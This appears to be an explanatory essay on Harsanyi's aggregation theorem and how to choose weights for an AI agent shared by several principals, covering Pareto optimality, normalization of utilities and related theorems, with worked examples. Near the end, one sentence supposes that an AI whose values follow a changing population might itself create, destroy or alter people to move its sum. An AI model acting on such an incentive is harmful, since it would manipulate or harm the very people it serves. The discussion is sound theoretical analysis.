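# Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem and the Choice of Weights for an AI That Serves Several Principals

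## One agent, several principals

When several people, companies or states share one AI agent, they have to settle how much it should favor each of them where their wishes conflict. Economists have long studied the related question of how a group should choose when its members want different things. The best-known answer, which John Harsanyi published in 1955, is to maximize a weighted sum of the members' utilities. This leaves the weights open, so the owners of a shared agent still have to agree on them.

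Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what it could mean for an AI system to serve two principals, setting aside the hard problem of getting it to serve even one faithfully. In one example, two nations, allies or adversaries, must decide whether to deploy an extremely powerful AI system together. In another, a couple buys a household robot and gives it conflicting orders. Critch expects people to keep disagreeing about ethical principles, and so treats the problem as a negotiation over what the agent will do.

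### Why share at all

Either party can walk away from that negotiation. The couple can buy two robots, which may then work against each other on their owners' behalf. The nations can each race to build their own system, with less time to make sure that it is safe and does what they want. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, think everyone loses in that race, and Critch says the main motive for the work is to avert it. The terms of sharing therefore matter, because if the parties find them unattractive or too complicated to negotiate, the shared system will never be built.

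The two-nation case is still hypothetical. The United States and China are coordinating on AI, but as rivals that own separate systems and intend to keep competing. In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to hold talks on advanced AI. By November the plans included a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents and an exchange of methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two leaders also want humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

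Parties that stay separate need not race recklessly either. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing. If it is high, only restraint is an equilibrium, and in between either can happen. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If they do, the value to each country of not reaching a deal (the disagreement point in bargaining theory) depends a good deal on how dangerous the technology is.

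For smaller cases, most of the experimental evidence favors sharing one agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one of its four settings, between four and sixteen researchers gave jobs to agents that shared a computing budget too small for all the jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for separate agents that could message each other and 7% for separate agents that could not. In another setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and the single agent honored one user's particular request about twice as often as the teams did.

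I would not lean on these numbers too hard.

Better instructions closed the gap in some settings. In a simulated clinic where urgent patients needed appointments, they raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. In the budget experiment, Paliskara and colleagues also assumed an answer to the question co-owners face. To score a result, they gave each job a value and multiplied it by a weight for its owner's priority, so "best possible" means best by weights the experimenters chose.

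Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption explicit in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. They describe a shared agent as maximizing a weighted sum of its users' utilities, within rules about authority and privacy, and they call the weights "externally specified". In one of their tests a chief executive's instruction overrides an engineer's, and in another, which involves scheduling a meeting, everyone counts equally. Even when the priorities are given, models follow them less accurately if users conflict. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out instructions with 86% accuracy when the users' requests were compatible and 62% when they clashed, while GLM-5.3, the best of the 26 models overall, fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%. Better models may well close the remaining gap, but that won't settle what the priorities should be. Yang and colleagues want authority in real deployments to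 come from an explicit policy that people can audit, and they want users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

### Principals, policies and utilities

A *principal* is a person, company or state on whose behalf the agent acts. The agent can be anything that follows a *policy*, a full plan for what to do after every possible history of observations. Critch and Russell count corporations as agents, as well as robots. The couple's robot needs a policy that covers, for example, the evening when one owner has asked for dinner and the other for silence. In the basic model, the principals agree on a policy before the agent starts, and the agent then carries it out. The model would have to be more complicated if the principals kept stepping in afterwards.

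Nobody knows in advance what the agent will observe, so choosing a policy means choosing a *lottery*, a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Those probabilities depend on a principal's *prior*, the probabilities the principal holds when the parties agree on the policy. Two principals with different priors therefore associate different lotteries with the same policy. Critch and Russell assume that each principal knows the other's prior and has already learned what they can from it, so any remaining difference is a standing disagreement. Principals judge a policy *ex ante* when they evaluate it before the agent has observed anything, each using their own prior.

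A *utility function* represents a principal's preferences over lotteries with numbers. Each outcome gets a number, and the principal prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, that is, the higher average once each number counts in proportion to its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions:

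- The person can compare any two lotteries.
- The comparisons never run in a circle.
- If one lottery is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Mixing the same third lottery into two others, with the same probability, does not change which of the two the person prefers.

The numbers contain less information than they seem to, because different sets of numbers can represent the same preferences. One of the robot's owners might assign 1 to an evening when the robot cooks dinner, 0.6 to one when it tidies, and 0 to one when it does nothing. Given a choice between certain tidying and a coin flip between dinner and nothing, this owner takes the tidying, because 0.6 is more than the coin flip's average of 0.5. Multiplying every number by ten makes the comparison 6 to 5, and then adding three to each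 makes it 9 to 8, but the owner still takes the tidying.

The multiplication changes none of the choices this owner could face, because it scales both sides of every comparison by the same factor. The 0.6 meant only that the owner finds tidying exactly as good as a 60% chance of dinner and a 40% chance of nothing, and that remains true after any such change. A utility function is therefore fixed only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, so an owner whose dinner scores 10 need not want dinner any more than an owner whose dinner scores 1. This causes no problem while each person's numbers are kept separate, but it does once somebody adds them together.

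### Three policies

Suppose two principals, A and B, share a prior and can choose among three policies. Policy X does everything A's way, policy Z does everything B's way, and policy M is a compromise.

| Policy | A's expected utility | B's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| M | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0 | 1 |
| Even chance of X or Z | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each principal's scale runs from 0 for the worst of the three policies to 1 for the best, only for convenience. A's 0.7 means that A finds M exactly as good as a 70% chance of X and a 30% chance of Z. B finds M as good as a 60% chance of Z and a 40% chance of X. So both prefer the compromise M to a coin toss between X and Z. Such compromises are fairly common when people care most about different things. For example, if A cares mainly about the cooking and B about quiet after nine, the robot can give each of them most of what they want.

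The last row of the table is a lottery over policies. Critch assumes that the agent can draw a random number before it observes anything, use it to pick a policy, and follow that policy from then on. Each principal's expected utility from the lottery is then the average of that principal's expected utilities from the policies, weighted by the probability of picking each one.

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy, lotteries included, makes one principal better off without making another worse off. Tossing a coin for control, which many people might consider fair, gives an even chance of X or Z. This is not Pareto optimal, because M gives A 0.7 instead of 0.5 and B 0.6 instead of 0.5.

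On a graph with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis, X is at the bottom right, Z is at the top left, and M is well above the straight line between them. Every lottery over the three policies falls within the triangle with these corners. The triangle's two upper edges form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of utility combinations that Pareto-optimal policies produce. On the scales chosen above, B gains 2 units for every unit A gives up along the edge from X to M, but only about 0.57 (0.4 divided by 0.7) along the edge from M to Z.

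Any lottery that gives both X and Z some chance falls below the frontier, even if it heavily favors one of them. A 90% chance of X and a 10% chance of Z gives A an expected utility of 0.9 and B 0.1. A two-thirds chance of X and a one-third chance of M also gives A 0.9, but it gives B 0.2.

Yet X itself is Pareto optimal, even though it gives B nothing, because every alternative gives A less. Critch points out that serving one of the two nations without regard for the other is also Pareto optimal, though no one would expect the nations to agree on it. (Under Critch's slightly looser definition, a policy fails only if another is better for both principals, but the frontier here is the same.) The Pareto optimal options are X, Z, M and every lottery along the two upper edges, and the weights are used to choose among them.

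### Who is on the list

The definition of Pareto optimality refers only to the principals, and Critch and Russell take the set of principals as given. That seems natural enough for the couple, but the set is less clear for a commercial agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the deploying organization, the operator and the end user as parties who may all have a claim on what the agent does, and treats the order of their claims as a governance choice that cannot be made on engineering grounds alone.

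The choice of which principals to list can change which policies are Pareto optimal, even before weights are discussed. Suppose A and B have a neighbor, C, who assigns a utility of 1 to both X and Z and 0 to the compromise M. With C on the list, an even chance of X or Z yields 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. Any chance of M would lower C's utility, and without M a lottery can only shift utility between A and B. The coin toss is therefore Pareto optimal for the three principals, though it was not for A and B alone. A, B or somebody else has to decide first whether C belongs on the list.

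## Harsanyi's theorem and what it leaves undetermined

Once the parties agree on who is on the list, they need a rule for choosing among the Pareto-optimal policies. The standard argument that this rule should be a weighted sum comes from Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi was writing about a person making moral judgments about a whole society, but the mathematics applies to anyone who decides on behalf of a group. *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) lists a family, the European Union, and an AI agent acting for several humans as examples.

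### The premises

For a shared agent, the theorem needs four premises:

- Each principal's preferences over lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so a utility function represents them.
- The agent's own preferences over lotteries meet the same conditions, so the agent has a utility function too.
- Everyone attaches the same probabilities to the same outcomes.
- Whenever every principal is indifferent between two lotteries, the agent is indifferent as well. Economists call this *Pareto indifference*.

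Now pick any utility function that represents A's preferences, any that represents B's, and any that represents the agent's. If the premises hold, there are fixed numbers *a*, *b* and *c* such that, for every lottery,

agent's utility = *a* × A's utility + *b* × B's utility + *c*.

The numbers *a* and *b* are the weights, and each additional principal adds a term. The constant *c* never affects a choice, because it adds the same amount to every option.

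The premise that everyone agrees on the probabilities is easy to overlook because it is built into the definition of a lottery. Harsanyi's lotteries resemble bets on a roulette wheel, where nobody disputes the odds. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that the theorem no longer holds when people differ in both their beliefs and their tastes.

Under Pareto indifference, if neither owner of the household robot cares whether it cleans with a blue cloth or a green one, the robot must not care either. The condition also covers lotteries, where it is much more restrictive than this example suggests.

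### The proof

Each lottery has a list of expected utilities, one for each principal. The list is (0.7, 0.6) for M and (0.5, 0.5) for an even chance of X or Z.

The agent's utility can depend only on this list of the principals' utilities. If two lotteries have the same list, every principal is indifferent between them, so the agent must be too.

Next, mix two lotteries half and half. Each principal's expected utility for the mixture lies halfway between the expected utilities of the two originals. The agent's does as well, since the agent also ranks lotteries by expected utility. The same holds for any other proportions. So as one moves in a straight line from one list to another, the agent's utility changes at a constant rate. (This is where the shared probabilities come in. A half-and-half mixture has to be half and half for everyone.)

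We can plot the agent's utility as a height above a plane whose axes are A's and B's utilities. This surface has a constant slope along every straight line, so it is flat. Its height is therefore a constant, plus a fixed amount for each unit of A's utility, plus another fixed amount for each unit of B's, and these two amounts are the weights in the weighted sum.

Suppose the agent assigns 3 to X, 4.2 to M and 4 to Z. The weights are then 2 for A and 3 for B, with a constant of 1. The calculation for M is 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.6 + 1 = 4.2. This isn't much of a test, though, because two weights and a constant can fit any values assigned to three options, provided the options don't lie on a line when plotted by their utilities for A and B.

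Suppose a fourth policy, N, splits every evening evenly and gives each principal a utility of 0.5. Both principals are indifferent between N and a coin toss between X and Z, so the agent must be indifferent as well. The theorem therefore rules out any value for the agent's utility for N other than 3.5, the average of 3 and 4.

Suppose the agent's designers like the evenness of N and have the agent score it 3.6 instead. The agent must then choose between N and a lottery with a 98% chance of the coin toss and a 2% chance of M. The lottery gives A 0.504 and B 0.502, so both principals prefer it to N. The agent scores the lottery at 3.514 and picks N. With a smaller bonus for N, the agent would make the same kind of mistake if the lottery's chance of M were small enough.

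Hänni gives a shorter proof using linear algebra. If the agent's utility function were not a linear combination of the principals' utilities and a constant, one could shift a little probability between outcomes in a way that changed the agent's expected utility but none of the principals', which would violate Pareto indifference.

### Which weights the premises allow

Nothing so far keeps the weights from being negative. Hänni points out that an agent that maximizes minus the sum of everyone's utilities is indifferent whenever all the principals are, so it meets Pareto indifference while working against them. Stronger conditions exclude it. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, lists them, following the economist John Weymark:

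| Condition on the agent | Weights |
|---|---|
| Indifferent whenever every principal is | Any sign |
| Also ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every principal does | Zero or positive |
| Also strictly prefers it if at least one of those principals does | Positive |

The three policies show why the last condition makes both principals' weights positive. A lottery with a 60% chance of Z and a 40% chance of X gives A an expected utility of 0.4 and B 0.6. B is indifferent between this lottery and M, while A prefers M by 0.3, so the agent must prefer M. The agent's utility for M exceeds its utility for the lottery by 0.3 times A's weight, so A's weight must be positive. Comparing M with a 70% chance of X and a 30% chance of Z shows in the same way that B's weight must be positive.

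The argument requires two lotteries between which only one principal has a preference. If such a pair exists for each principal, the weights are also unique, apart from a common factor. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes none of the agent's choices, so the parties can scale them to sum to one, turning weights of 2 and 3 into 0.4 and 0.6.

Sometimes no such pair exists. Suppose A and a third principal, C, have identical utilities. Weights of 0.3 for A and 0.2 for C produce exactly the same agent as 0.5 and 0, or even 0.7 and −0.2. Only their sum, 0.5, is determined, and A and C would be wasting their time if they argued over how to divide it. (So the table has to be read as meaning that zero or positive weights are always available, and not that every set of weights describing the agent has those signs.)

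If X and Z were the only policies, the two principals would want exactly opposite things. B's utility would always be one minus A's, so only the difference between the weights would matter. The agent would choose the policy preferred by whichever principal had the larger weight.

Harsanyi's own proof avoided these cases by accident. According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), it assumed that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another, an assumption Harsanyi did not state until 1992. Later proofs drop this assumption, but their weights may not be unique.

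Even unique weights only describe preferences the agent already has. Suppose each owner's scale runs from 0 for their worst evening to 1 for their best, and the robot can give either owner either evening, whatever the other one gets. A weight of 0.4 on A then means that the robot is indifferent between giving A the best evening and B the worst, and a gamble with a 40% chance that both have their best evening and a 60% chance that both have their worst. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk build their proof on comparisons of this kind.

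A robot with a weight of 0.9 on A would need a 90% chance instead, but it would also satisfy all the premises, as would a robot with any other positive weights. The premises give the owners no reason to build one rather than another. Harsanyi knew this in 1955, as Mongin and Pivato note, and accepted that each moral observer would have their own weights.

The economist Amartya Sen also objected that the original theorem deals with only one fixed set of preferences. It therefore allows the weights to change from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.1 when B's tastes change. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answered this objection by proving a version for rules that cover every possible combination of utility functions. Such a rule must satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that it ranks any two options using only the utilities those options give the principals.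 Mongin showed that the same weights must then apply to every combination.

This version suits owners who sign a contract before they know everything they will want, but it doesn't determine the weights. To get equal weights, d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, had to add the condition that swapping utility numbers between people makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Accepting that condition nearly amounts to assuming equal weights, and equal weights are still meaningful only if everyone's utility is measured on a common scale.

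### Weights and the frontier

Harsanyi's theorem concerns an agent that has preferences over every lottery. Parties who only want to choose one policy can use a different result with weaker assumptions. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal, in the weak sense that no other policy is better for both principals, exactly when it maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The agent needs no preferences of its own, and the principals can assign different probabilities, because each expected utility can be calculated from that principal's own prior.

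One half of the proof is short. If one policy is better than another for both principals, it has a higher weighted sum, so no policy can be better for both than one with the highest sum.

The other half is geometric. Because the agent can choose among policies at random, the utility pairs it can achieve form a convex shape, meaning one without dents. The pairs that are better for both principals than a given Pareto-optimal point lie above and to the right of that point, in a convex region that doesn't overlap the shape. A straight line can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap. Here the line passes through the Pareto-optimal point, and its slope gives the weights.

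Without lotteries, the result fails. Suppose the only options are X, Z and a poor compromise worth 0.4 to each principal. Neither X nor Z is better than the compromise for both principals, so the compromise is Pareto optimal. Yet no weights select it, because under any weights it scores 0.4 and either X or Z scores at least 0.5. If the agent can toss a coin between X and Z, both principals prefer the toss to the compromise, which is then no longer Pareto optimal.

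In the original example, let *w* be A's weight and 1 − *w* be B's. X scores *w*, M scores 0.6 + 0.1*w*, and Z scores 1 − *w*.

| A's weight | X | M | Z | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.70 | Z |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | M |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | X, M or any lottery between them |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.20 | X |

M beats Z when A's weight is above 4/11 (about 0.36) and beats X when that weight is below 2/3. These limits come from the slopes of the frontier. Moving from X to M, for example, gives B two units for each unit A loses, so the agent prefers M when it values B's two units more than A's one.

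A weight is therefore not a share of the benefits. Raising A's weight from 0.4 to 0.65 does not change the outcome, but raising it from 0.66 to 0.67 cuts B's utility from 0.6 to 0. B gets the same utility with a weight of 0.3 as with a weight of zero.

If A's weight is exactly 2/3, the weights don't determine a policy. Every lottery between X and M has the same score, even though A's utility rises from 0.7 to 1 as B's falls from 0.6 to 0. If the parties have settled on a two-thirds chance of X and a one-third chance of M, no weights will make the agent choose that lottery over all the others, so the parties would have to write the lottery itself into the agreement.

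A weight of zero creates a different problem. Suppose the robot has one more policy, which does everything A's way and also wakes B at five every morning. A doesn't mind whether B is woken, so A's utility is 1, as it is under X, but B's falls to −0.2. If all the weight is on A, this policy ties with X and the robot may well choose it. No policy is better than this one for both principals, so it satisfies Critch's definition, even though X is better for B and no worse for A. Any positive weight on B breaks the tie in favor of X.

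### Do the premises suit a shared agent?

Two parties who share an agent can arrive at a weighted sum without assuming that the agent has a utility function. If each party ranks policies by expected utility and the agent can randomize, Critch's result applies, and for any policy that maximizes no weighted sum of their utilities, another policy would make both parties better off. This holds even if critics of weighted sums are right to reject the assumption that the agent has a utility function, as they often do. Peter Diamond, for instance, objected in 1967 that a fair lottery can be better than any of its outcomes, which expected utility doesn't allow.

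Pareto indifference is more open to doubt. Hänni sees reason to accept it only where people's preferences concern their own welfare, and suspects that some groups have aims they do not hold on behalf of any member. Suppose neither owner cares whether the robot disturbs a neighbor who is not one of its principals. Under Pareto indifference, the robot must be indifferent too. If the manufacturer still wants the robot to be considerate, the manufacturer has to add the neighbor, or itself, to the principals.

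Others object on grounds of equality. The coin toss between X and Z and the even split N give the principals the same expected utilities, but after the toss one of them has everything and the other nothing. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that someone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition. Rejecting it allows the mistake described above, where the agent chose N over a lottery that both principals preferred. An outside regulator might accept that, but it is harder to see why A and B would, since they are negotiating for themselves and could both do better.

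### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Harsanyi offered the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Sen and Weymark accepted the mathematics but not this interpretation, because the theorem's utilities record which gambles a person would accept and might not measure welfare. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes Sen as writing that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such" but only linearity.

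B's utility of 0.6 for M might mean that M gives B 60% of the welfare that Z would, counting from X as zero. Or M might give B only 36% of that welfare, and B might dislike risk enough to refuse to trade M for a gamble between Z and X unless the chance of Z is at least 60%. B's utility would then be the square root of B's welfare. If the same is true of A, M gives A a welfare of 0.49 and B 0.36. With equal weights, M has the highest total utility of the three policies, 1.3 against 1 for X or Z, but the lowest total welfare, 0.85 against 1.

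Weymark added that the sum itself depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers to represent preferences. If everybody's expected utilities were cubed, each person would still rank all the lotteries in the same order, but the agent's new utility would no longer be a weighted sum of the principals' new utilities.

Greaves replies that Harsanyi could not have got the scale of welfare wrong, because the word "welfare" never had a precise enough scale. If someone says that one cubic package is twice as big as another, they could mean the length of its sides, the area of its faces or its volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves argues that people before the 1940s could similarly say that one life was better than another, but not exactly how much better, and that using gambles to measure the difference gives a vague word a precise meaning.

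Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several ways to define amounts of welfare without using gambles, and each requires its own assumption. One could ask how many years in a middling state are as good as one year in an excellent state, but this assumes that welfare adds up over time. One could count the smallest noticeable steps in pleasure, but then more sensitive people gain more from the same raise. None of these is obviously better than gambles, which supports Greaves's position. Even so, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think Sen was right that the theorem cannot support utilitarianism by itself. The argument also needs the claim that equal gains in welfare always bring equal gains in utility.

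Fleurbaey and Mongin try to derive that claim. They start with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up welfare. They assume that this ranking can extend to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, including the Pareto condition. They prove that, if people's interests vary enough, the welfare numbers must be utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

In the square-root example, a utilitarian who maximizes expected total welfare prefers the coin toss between X and Z, with an expected total of 1, to M, with 0.85, even though A and B both prefer M. The assumption above forbids Fleurbaey and Mongin's utilitarian from overruling them, but someone who thinks welfare matters more than preference could reasonably insist on doing so. Fleurbaey and Mongin's proof and Greaves's defense both support a weighted sum of welfare, but not equal weights.

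Two owners bargaining over a robot can mostly ignore this objection. They want the robot to act on their preferences, including their preferences about risk, and the theorem's utilities represent those preferences. The objection matters more when someone justifies equal weights by saying that everyone's welfare counts equally. If utility is not proportional to welfare, an agent that weights utilities equally does not weight gains in welfare equally.

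### A sum for all of humanity

Mennen, in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applied the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Such an AI would have to combine the wishes of billions of people, and Mennen argued that it should put their utility functions on a common scale and add them up.

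Many people resist maximizing a weighted sum of utilities because of utility monsters, imaginary beings that gain so much from every resource that an agent maximizing the total would give them everything. Mennen replied that an AI that does not maximize such a sum may make a choice that is bad for every member of the population. Mennen made the same objection to adding a term for equality, and considered the term unnecessary because people's own aversion to risk already gives the AI reason to avoid extremes.

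The argument uses a slightly different premise from Harsanyi's. Mennen assumes that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everybody does, and that everybody ranks at least one pair of options the same way. These assumptions imply Pareto indifference. Suppose everyone is indifferent between P and Q, but the AI prefers P. If we mix a tiny chance of the option everyone likes better into Q, and the same chance of the option everyone likes less into P, then everyone prefers the new Q to the new P, so the AI must too. This holds however tiny the chance is, so the AI cannot have preferred the original P.

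Harsanyi's theorem makes a good case for some weighted sum of utilities, but a weaker one for adding them with equal weights. The theorem allows any positive weights, including a tiny weight on a utility monster's utility. Whether the monster gets everything depends on that weight and on the scale used for its utility, and the unanimity condition doesn't determine either.

Mennen also assumed a fixed population with fixed preferences, arguing that an AI whose values followed a changing population would not act consistently over time. If the AI's values do follow such changes, people have a reason to create, destroy or alter other people to move the sum in their favor, and the AI might too. For example, if everyone has the same weight, a group whose members all want the same thing can double its combined weight relative to everyone else's by doubling its numbers. A company could try this on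 a smaller scale by listing a subsidiary as a separate principal. Fixing the list of those who count prevents such tricks, but people born later then count only as far as somebody already on the list cares about them.

Real people are also not rational in the sense the theorem requires. If someone prefers dinner to tidying, tidying to silence, and silence to dinner, no utility function represents those preferences, so there is nothing to weight. Extrapolation might remove such inconsistencies, but there would usually be several ways to do it, leading to different utility functions, and the designer of the procedure would be choosing among them. Companies and states can have cyclic preferences too. A board of three directors, each with consistent preferences, can prefer X to M, M to Z, and Z to X if it decides by majority vote.

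## Why equal weights need a common scale

Policies X, M and Z give A utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0, and give B utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1. If both principals have a weight of 1, X and Z each score 1 and M scores 1.3, so the agent chooses M. Multiplying A's utilities by ten, to 10, 7 and 0, doesn't change A's preferences, but X now scores 10, M 7.6 and Z 1, so the agent chooses X.

The agent would have made the same switch if A's utility numbers had stayed the same and A's weight had risen to ten times B's. Choosing a weight and choosing a unit of utility are therefore the same choice. As Börgers and Choo (2017) explain in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, the weight and the utility function together determine how much a person's preferences matter. Two owners who agree on "equal weights" but not on units have therefore not settled how much each owner's preferences matter.

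The agent's choice stays the same if the zero points move or if everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same factor, and d'Aspremont and Mongin prove that this follows from the agent's own rationality. The choice does depend on the size of one person's unit relative to another's, which can't be inferred from people's choices among gambles.

Börgers and Choo describe a way to state the relative importance of two people without mentioning utility. It measures how many percentage points of probability the agent would move from A's best outcome to A's worst in exchange for moving one point from B's worst outcome to B's best. This rate is one point in the original example and a tenth of a point after the rewriting. The owners could write the rate into their contract, but they would still need a reason to pick one rate over another.

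### Ways to choose the scale

A *normalization* is a rule that puts different people's utilities on one scale so that they can be added. The best-known one gives each person's worst outcome a 0 and best outcome a 1. Adding the results with equal weights is called *relative utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens 1999). It treats the gap between worst and best as equally important for everyone. The numbers for X, M and Z are already on this scale, so M is the relative utilitarian choice.

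*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues instead that everyone's utilities should be given the same variance, because this most plausibly gives people an equal say. Variance measures how far a person's utilities typically lie from their average, so this method equalizes the typical difference between outcomes but not the gap between the best and worst. The two principals' utilities for X, M and Z have almost the same spread, and the agent still chooses M.

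The methods give different results when one person is pickier than the other. Suppose the household robot can do ten things. A loves one of them and finds the other nine equally bad, while B likes five equally and dislikes the other five equally. On a 0-to-1 scale, A's standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.3 and B's is 0.5. Equalizing the standard deviations makes the gap between A's best and worst outcomes count 1.67 times as much as B's.

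This depends on how one counts the options. If the manufacturer lists A's favorite task nine times, once for each color of cloth, A likes nine options out of eighteen, and A's gap falls to about 0.9 times B's. Relative utilitarianism gives the same result however often a task is listed. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes another method, which equalizes the gap between the best outcome and the average, but repeating a task on the list can change that average too.

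Other proposals take the unit from something outside the list of options. *Weighted utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the market* defends using the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) mentions axioms that equalize the value of a little extra income at a poverty line. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) counts utilities as comparable exactly when they share a unit, and works out when a group's utilities do.

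Money has the same difficulty as a common unit, even for companies. Suppose A values an hour of the robot's time at three dollars, B values a dollar as much as two hours, and we can give either an hour to A or two dollars to B. Measured in dollars, A would gain 3 and B would gain 2, so A should get the hour. Measured in hours, A would gain 1 and B would gain 4, so B should get the money. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) uses a similar case to show that consumer surplus, the usual measure of what buyers gain from a market, depends on the good used to measure it.

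Their pricing example shows that a money scale and a 0-to-1 scale can rank the same two options differently. A monopolist can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. The single price raises total consumer surplus from $71,250 to $82,500. On the 0-to-1 scale, each group is at 0 when the price is so high that nobody buys and at 1 when the price equals the cost of production. Moving to the single price takes students from 0.25 to about 0.06 and adults from 0.25 to about 0.33. If the two groups are the same size, separate prices give the higher total on this scale, because students lose a larger share of their possible surplus than adults gain, even though adults gain more dollars than students lose.

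### Peitler and Schlag's theorems

Peitler and Schlag also derive the 0-to-1 scale from general conditions on fair and consistent choice. They start from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which showed that no rule for combining people's preferences can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. They distinguish the *menu*, the options available now, from the larger set of options that are possible in the setting. A rule takes a menu and everyone's preferences, and ranks the lotteries over that menu. Their versions of Arrow's conditions are:

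- **Rationality.** The ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- **Strong Pareto.** If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, it ranks at least as high, and strictly higher if anyone strictly prefers it.
- **Anonymity.** Swapping preferences between people leaves the ranking unchanged.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The ranking depends only on people's preferences over the menu.
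- **Menu independence.** Taking an option off the menu does not change how the others rank.

Arrow assumed the last condition without stating it.

The running example shows why no rule can satisfy all five. A prefers X to M and B prefers M to X, and the two independence conditions forbid using anything else to rank this pair, including how either principal compares X and M with Z. Swapping A's and B's preferences has the same effect as swapping the names of X and M, so anonymity makes the two options tie. (This assumes that the options' names don't matter, which Peitler and Schlag derive from the other conditions when enough options are possible.) By the same argument, M ties with Z, and X with Z. A rational agent must then be indifferent between M and a coin toss between X and Z. But both principals prefer M to the coin toss, so this indifference violates strong Pareto.

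At least one of the conditions must be dropped, and Peitler and Schlag think the independence conditions are too strict. They borrow an example from Pearce about five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer x, which gives them 1,001 toys each, to y, which gives them 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that y would cure. If we consider only who prefers what, x wins by four to one. To see how little the four have at stake, we must compare one extra toy with something that is not one of the options, such as their own deaths.

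They cite Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest as an objection to menu independence. The guest politely leaves the last apple in the bowl but would happily take one if there were two.

Their replacement conditions use comparability. An option is *comparable* to a set of others if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over that set, though the lottery can differ from person to person. M is comparable to X and Z, because A finds it as good as a 70% chance of X and B finds it as good as a 60% chance of Z. An option is not comparable only if somebody finds it better than everything in the set or worse than everything in it.

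Peitler and Schlag then prove two theorems, keeping rationality, strong Pareto and anonymity in both:

| Independence condition kept | Independence condition weakened | Each person's 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Only removing comparable options from the menu must leave the ranking unchanged | Worst and best on the menu |
| Menu independence | Only preferences about comparable options outside the menu must not matter | Worst and best of all possible options |

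In each case, the only rule that meets the conditions adds up the 0-to-1 utilities with equal weights. The theorems assume at least 2*n* + 4 possible options for *n* people (eight for two people). With fewer than 2*n* + 1 options, other rules meet the conditions too.

With A and B, the proof of the menu version starts from a menu of only X and Z. X is A's best option and B's worst, and Z is the reverse, so the swapping argument makes them tie. M is comparable to X and Z, so they must still tie when M is added. By Harsanyi's theorem the agent maximizes a weighted sum, and on the 0-to-1 scale X's score is A's weight and Z's score is B's. Because X and Z tie, the two weights must be equal. When a menu lacks options like X and Z, Peitler and Schlag add suitable ones, find the weights, and then remove the added options.

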